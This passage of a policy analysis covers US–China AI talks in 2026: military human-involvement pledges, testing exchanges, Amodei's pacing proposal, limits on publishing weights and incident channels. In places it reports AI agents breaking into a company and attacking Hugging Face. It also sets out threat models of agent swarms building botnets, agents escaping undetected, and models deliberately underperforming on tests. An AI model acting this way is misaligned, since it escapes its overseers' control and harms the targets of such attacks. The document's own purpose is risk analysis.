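Bessent made the most specific statement about frontier models on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and added that "we also expect to exchange best practices" on testing advanced models before release.

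Bessent said "expect", which is weaker than a promise, and he was speaking only for the US government. The Chinese accounts of the September and November meetings don't mention an exchange on testing. Bessent also warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences.

Even so, this would be useful to exchange. China's compulsory test mostly measures what a chatbot says, so its regulators could learn a lot from Americans who measure what a model can do. The Americans have less to gain from China's official test, but they could learn from Chinese bodies that have tested Chinese models for hacking and loss of control.

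Tests of dangerous abilities are hard to share because a good test is also a guide to building the ability. The American government has classified its own hacking tests and seems unlikely to give them to a country whose companies it accuses of stealing from American models. The two sides could more easily share general methods that would help evaluators more than attackers, such as how to retrain an open model before testing it or how to tell when a model is deliberately underperforming.

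### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

The Chinese account is broader and less specific about the military. According to Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep the technology under human control. The accounts are compatible, since keeping all AI under human control would include military AI. But Xi was describing what the countries should do, while Bessent described something the leaders had already agreed on. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the military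 understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

The leaders did put other things in writing that day, including a declaration with Russia that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The military AI understanding may therefore have been less settled than Bessent suggested, or perhaps nobody had time to negotiate a text.

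Without a text, the understanding could mean several things. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions from the same interview:

- People should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved.

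Under the first version, an AI system on a warship couldn't shoot down an incoming missile by itself. The third would allow this, and might also let a drone choose its own targets once a person had started the operation. The word "involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed for nuclear weapons.

A recent American mistake shows why the word matters. CCTV, citing CNN, reported that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. An analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo, and officers caught the error only at the last moment, because they decided to check the report. Bessent's rule would not have prevented the mistake, since people were involved throughout.

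Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, similarly told VOA that he supports the understanding but thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions people must make. He says China's armed forces want AI to decide faster than an enemy, which gives them a reason to keep human checks short. The Pentagon has the same incentive, since its strategy this year calls for an "AI-first" force.

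Trump's own remarks do little to clarify what the two countries agreed. On 19 November he told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The next day he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins". He later told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, HuffPost Greece reports.

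### Did the November session happen?

The two governments had agreed to hold the next round of their dialogue by November. The Korea Times guessed in September that this meant the Trump–Xi meeting, and Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. If the leaders' meeting counts as that round, it took place on time and produced the military understanding. Neither government seems to have announced a separate meeting of officials or published an agenda, a list of participants or any results on testing.

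The people in charge of the dialogue are mostly economic officials. Bessent described himself to Congress in September as "the person who manages the relationship with China on AI", according to Yeni Şafak. His counterpart at the New York talks, He Lifeng, handles trade. These officials are senior, meet often and can reach their presidents. But their involvement also ties AI risk to tariffs and chip sales, so either side might stall on one subject to gain something on another.

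So far the talks have continued despite such disputes. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said competition wouldn't affect the military understanding. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

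| Item | What kind of commitment | Who runs it | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Principle | No joint US–China body | Not applicable |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Channel | The two governments, under Biden and Xi | One session |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Principle | Each country's own leaders | Not applicable |
| AI or "SI" dialogue, May and September 2026 | Channel | Bessent; He Lifeng led the Chinese side in September | Leaders discussed AI in November; no separate session announced |
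| Incident channel, September 2026 | Channel, with no announced duty to report | Not announced | No public evidence |
| Exchange on testing, November 2026 | An American expectation | Not announced | No public evidence |
| People involved in military decisions, November 2026 | Principle, unwritten | Each country's own forces | Not applicable |

The promise to build the incident channel comes closest to an obligation, but a government could keep that promise without ever sending a warning.

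### What the agreements leave out

None of the announced agreements mentions open weights. Bessent said in the November interview that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, but his remedy was for American companies to stay ahead rather than for China to publish less. China's draft export controls deal with open weights separately, and Beijing can change the controls without consulting Washington.

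The agreements don't limit development either. A company in the United States or China can train a model of any size, including one that improves itself, without breaking any commitment the leaders have announced. OpenAI has its definition of "Critical", and China's ministries have proposed thresholds for AI that writes malicious code, but the two governments haven't agreed on how dangerous a model must be before both of them act.

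Neither side can verify that the other is keeping to the military understanding, because no outsider can see whether a person or a program chose a target. An agreement to talk is easier to check, since each government can see whether the other turns up.

Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. The record so far fits that reading, but it also fits a simpler one, that both governments have agreed to the steps that required the least sacrifice. Such agreements can still be useful, because a working communication channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding even if the governments agree on nothing else.

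### What scientists have agreed

Scientists from the two countries have gone much further in unofficial meetings. The best-known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which produced the April 2026 warning that Yao and Zhang signed.

In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. A system shouldn't copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help, or seek power improperly. It also shouldn't substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its makers about whether it might do any of these things.

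The governments have no shared threshold, and these lines are the closest thing to one, but they still need numbers, such as how much help with a weapon counts as substantial. The line on cyberattacks has arguably been crossed already. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack without help, and OpenAI's agents broke into a real company in July. Neither case triggered an automatic response, because the scientists had no power to require one.

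A second statement, from Venice in September 2024, dealt with that problem. It called for an international body through which national authorities would agree on registering models, reporting incidents and setting "tripwires" (warning signs that would trigger a planned response). It also called for research into verification. The governments' incident channel covers a small part of this. Participants at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 asked governments to agree on red lines that they could verify, and developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them.

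The scientists could agree more easily than the governments because the organisers invited people who already worried about extreme risks, and nobody who signed had to give up a product or a weapon. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that most experts in either country would accept these rules. Still, Chinese and American scientists described the dangers in the same terms and signed the same text, which their governments haven't yet done in the 2026 AI talks.

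The scientists have also kept discussing topics the governments avoid. At Concordia AI's forum in Shanghai in summer 2026, Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, joined Chinese speakers to discuss open weights, global governance and recursive self-improvement. Some of these ideas can reach officials through Xue Lan, a State Council adviser who also spoke there, though his advice may not change government policy.

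## Which agreements do the differences rule out?

For now, the differences rule out any agreement to slow frontier AI by as much as Amodei wants. They also make a shared limit on publishing model weights very hard to reach. The two countries could still agree to test for the worst dangers in narrow ways and to warn each other of incidents, because each side would give up fairly little and neither measure depends on when more dangerous systems arrive.

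### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was convinced of this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

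Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well.

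But in a passage quoted by Qian, he also wrote that the American lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, he argued, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

Suppose American companies would reach some capability in January 2028 and Chinese companies would reach it seven months later, in August. If the American companies delay by a year and the Chinese companies don't, the Chinese companies will reach it five months before the Americans, which is the length of the delay minus the original American lead.

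The answer depends on which estimate of the American lead we use. The measured lag of Chinese models is roughly four to seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch AI's seven-month average, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

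| American lead | Shortfall if the US delays by one year | Shortfall if the US delays by two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| 7 months | 5 months | 17 months |
| 9 months (ChinaTalk) | 3 months | 15 months |
| 12 months (top of Amodei's range) | None, but no lead remains | 12 months |

So on Amodei's premises, either China has to take part or the American lead has to grow. He wants to widen the lead by tightening limits on chips and preventing the theft of models. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he thinks this could work over the next three to five years, which is much too late for a botnet that might arrive within a year. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he also calls a global agreement on the pace of development "unlikely".

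In his sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he suggests a more modest speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. A new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic already makes its frontier models wait 14 days. The American lead would be long enough for at least one 90-day wait, though every new generation of models would need another. Each wait should delay progress by less than its full length, because people and older models could continue the research.

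### Would Chinese developers keep their speed?

The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would progress just as fast without American models to follow. ChinaTalk doubts this and compares these developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They can distil American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data for much less a few months after it goes on sale.

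ChinaTalk relies on estimates by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese labs, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap. Without American models to learn from, Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. There is little evidence for the size of this effect, and other estimates vary a lot.

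How much this matters depends on how far Chinese developers would slow down. Suppose American companies start seven months ahead and work at half speed for two years, which sets them back by a year:

- If Chinese developers keep their full speed, they finish five months ahead.
- If they drop to three-quarters speed, the Americans finish one month ahead.
- If they also drop to half speed, the American lead stays at seven months.

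Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. Chinese developers probably wouldn't slow down immediately, because they could keep learning from existing American models. They would miss American help most when they tried to go beyond those models. So their dependence does more to keep them from overtaking the United States than from catching up.

Amodei's campaign against distillation could also make an American slowdown less effective at slowing Chinese developers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, Chinese developers should fall further behind, but they will also rely less on American models.

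The effects of an American slowdown also depend on what is slowed. ChinaTalk thinks that limiting computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models would reduce the lead less, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from them. But a company can still run an unreleased model internally, and the July break-in began inside an OpenAI test. Delaying releases therefore does little to prevent loss of control, which is one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting to slow down.

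In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States' lead of a few months is the wrong measure. He estimates that the country has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The United States could therefore match China's research speed with part of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and ordinary services. He adds that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that a steadier pace might have avoided some of this delay.

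This argument is weaker if China pools its computing power while American companies keep competing with each other, an objection Parrack considers. The argument also depends on keeping American models secure, since China could wipe out much of the lead overnight by stealing their weights.

Amodei's premise is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese developers would slow down somewhat. A one-year delay by the United States alone looks risky but not hopeless. A two-year delay would be a gamble even if Chinese developers slowed down considerably.

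### Why both governments refused

Trump rejected the idea within days, arguing that the United States couldn't risk losing its lead. The American public may be easier to persuade. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast.

China also rejected a coordinated slowdown in a diplomatic statement, according to Kendra Schaefer on the Trivium China Podcast. A China Daily opinion piece called Amodei's essay a "self-serving bid for profit". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, another state newspaper, which described his proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and exclude China from global governance.

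The Global Times has a point about the terms. Amodei wants China to accept limits on its AI while the United States keeps restricting its access to chips. American companies would give up revenue and some of their lead, but China would give up its chance to catch up. If Chinese officials also think loss of control is unlikely soon, they would see little benefit in return. Disagreement about how soon AI will become dangerous and a lack of trust are therefore both obstacles to an agreement.

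A two-player model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute describes a similar situation, in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece by Aditya Sinha, the model's follower stops sprinting if its fear of a catastrophe grows, but not if it has fewer chips. The model is too simple to settle what Beijing would do, but it suggests that evidence of danger might persuade a follower to stop sprinting when chip controls can't.

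Qian objects that no American lead will ever feel large enough, because American anxiety about China draws on much more than frontier capability. Many people think China has an advantage in data, for example, but she points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and that developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western internet. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. Some people want to get ahead through AI that improves itself, which pacing is supposed to restrain.

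She is probably right that a longer lead wouldn't settle the argument by itself. It could if officials said in advance how many months would be enough, but none seems to have done so. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States is already in a position to take reasonable precautions.

Even if both governments wanted to slow down, they would have trouble checking each other. Amodei's model for a limit on the speed of AI progress is SALT, the Cold War talks in which Washington and Moscow limited their missiles. Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles, while a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. He points to the 1963 test ban, which covered nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance and left out underground ones. A limit on chips or computing power would be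 easier to check than a limit on progress, but Amodei concedes that companies might get around it.

According to Kumari, he wrote in his first essay that any agreement with an authoritarian government must either have strong verification or be narrow enough that cheating wouldn't bring a decisive military advantage. Verification would take time to develop. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to prepare for internationally coordinated pacing of AI development, and IFP recommends using the existing US–China dialogue to work on verification measures now. That work would be useful even though neither government currently wants to slow down.

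### A limit on publishing weights

Disagreement over openness is the main obstacle to a shared limit on publishing weights. Such a limit would deprive Chinese start-ups of a way to win customers and leave Beijing with less to offer developing countries. OpenAI and Anthropic would give up almost nothing, since they already keep their best models closed, and they would no longer face some cheap competitors. Meta, Nvidia and the American start-ups that build on open models would lose more than OpenAI and Anthropic.

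Without such a limit, an agreement on closed models would only work for a few months. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that every company offering a model with advanced hacking skills must check its customers and block dangerous requests. At the measured lag between closed and open models, someone could publish an equally capable open model four to seven months later, and its users could remove the filters. The agreement would give defenders time to fix their software, but it wouldn't keep the capability away from criminals.

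A limit on publishing model weights has to include every country with a capable developer, because anyone in the world can download weights once they are uploaded. If a third country stayed outside the agreement, a developer there could take an existing Chinese open model, train it further and publish the result. An agreement to slow development is different, because one small country staying out might make little difference.

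An agreement between only the United States and China might hold fairly well at first. The two countries build most frontier models, and the United States alone has 74% of the world's computing power, according to a White House report that Kumari cites through Fortune. But training a model to a given standard gets cheaper over time, so more countries would become able to undermine the agreement.

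Those countries also have reasons to resist it. Sinha notes that every measure Amodei proposes for slowing China would also slow India. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes giving authority over the most dangerous systems to a body that works with the United Nations and extends beyond any one group of countries. This would give outsiders a reason to accept the rules, but the Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI.

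Compliance would be unusually easy to check because anyone can see when a company publishes weights, and evaluators can download them and measure what the model can do. But by then the release can't be undone, so an agreement would need a test before publication, or penalties severe enough to make companies cautious.

### Could national controls become a shared limit?

The American order of June and the Chinese proposal of October show that both governments are willing to use export controls on AI, but the controls overlap little. The American order restricted foreigners' use of closed models, which the Chinese proposal would mostly leave alone. The proposal would cover the publication of weights, which American export rules generally exempt.

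The best starting point is the draft's ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code above certain thresholds. A company couldn't lawfully publish a model covered by the ban. If the United States adopted a similar threshold for the weights of American models, each country could enforce its own law without a treaty and monitor what the other's companies published.

The June order is a less useful starting point for an agreement. It set no threshold, its legal basis was weak, and Washington withdrew it after 18 days. Export controls also exist to protect the country that imposes them, so either government could relax its rules to help its own companies or tighten them during a trade dispute.

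Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier of hacking ability wouldn't work as a shared limit either. That limit rises whenever an American company releases a better closed model, so it could eventually allow almost anything. A shared limit would have to be based on what a model can do, regardless of what other models can already do.

### Common tests

The two countries could use the same test, or each could accept the other's results. Accepting each other's results would make little sense today, because the official Chinese test mostly covers content, while the American ones mostly cover dangerous capabilities.

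A common test for a few severe dangers is more realistic. Amodei thinks China might accept some narrower agreements, including one on testing for acute risks. Beijing would have to add a real test of dangerous capabilities, and Washington would have to share methods it keeps secret. Neither would need to change its rules on political speech or privacy.

Trust would still be a problem, and the difference over openness makes it a bigger one for China. American evaluators can download Kimi or GLM and test it without asking anyone in China. They can also check that the company published the same file it had submitted for testing. Chinese evaluators can't do either with Claude or GPT. They would need access to the model without its outer filters, and Anthropic doesn't even sell ordinary access to companies based in China.

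Embedded evaluators could in theory fill this gap, but American companies already find it hard to open up to American evaluators. Mowshowitz says the companies haven't fully delivered the employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. They would presumably give a Chinese inspector much less access. Beijing might not trust an American evaluator's report either. David Sacks has complained that METR, an American evaluator, shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

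A more practical arrangement would let each country's evaluators test its own models with an agreed method and explain their results to the other side. IFP recommends that national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and ways to verify compliance. The institutes could compare methods on an older open model, which both sides can already study, before discussing a current closed one. This arrangement would make the results easier to compare, but it wouldn't prove that a company had tested its newest model honestly.

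### Warning each other of incidents

An agreement to warn each other requires the least from the two governments, and they have already announced a channel for it. Neither would have to delay a model or keep its weights private. Each would have to admit embarrassing failures, though, and might reveal weaknesses in its networks or how much its intelligence services know.

The main obstacle is a lack of trust. Schaefer's expectation that Beijing would close itself off after a serious incident also applies here. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. Sinha complains that the first essay had three paragraphs on chips but only one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing, even though warnings might help change Beijing's view of the danger.

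Neither side could check that the other was reporting everything. If an American agent attacked a Chinese hospital, the hospital would probably notice eventually, so Washington would have a good reason to report the attack. An agent that escaped and did no visible damage abroad would be much easier to hide. The agreement should therefore work best for attacks that cross borders, which are also the ones most likely to cause a dangerous misunderstanding.

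Sharing information about incidents could also make larger agreements easier. Logs of an AI agent attacking a Chinese network would be harder for a Chinese official to dismiss than an American chief executive's essay, which the official may see as a sales pitch.

### Which agreements need a shared timeline?

An agreement to slow down has immediate drawbacks, so it makes sense only if both countries think serious danger is fairly near. The other agreements are useful under a much wider range of forecasts.

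| Agreement | If more dangerous systems are near | If they are decades away |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing development | Gives safety work time to catch up | Delays useful technology for little benefit |
| Limit on publishing weights above a stated capability | Keeps dangerous models from spreading | Affects few or no models |
| Common tests | Help identify a dangerous model before release | Cost some money and reassure both sides |
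| Incident warnings | Help prevent a mistaken retaliation | Still help with the attacks that already happen |

A limit on releasing model weights avoids the argument about when dangerous systems will arrive, because it takes effect only when a model reaches the stated capability. Models may already have reached that point in hacking, so the limit would burden Chinese companies now. Many coding customers want models that are good at finding software flaws, and people who defend computer systems need them too.

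Biology looks like a better subject for a first agreement. Few customers choose a model because it can help design a pathogen, so companies would lose little business by keeping such a model private. Amodei and Tencent's chief scientist have both warned about this danger. The narrowest agreement with China that Amodei has proposed is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons.

The two countries would still have to agree on how much help is too much, which Anthropic hasn't made clear even for its own exercises. Evaluators would also have to compare results without giving each other a list of the most dangerous questions.
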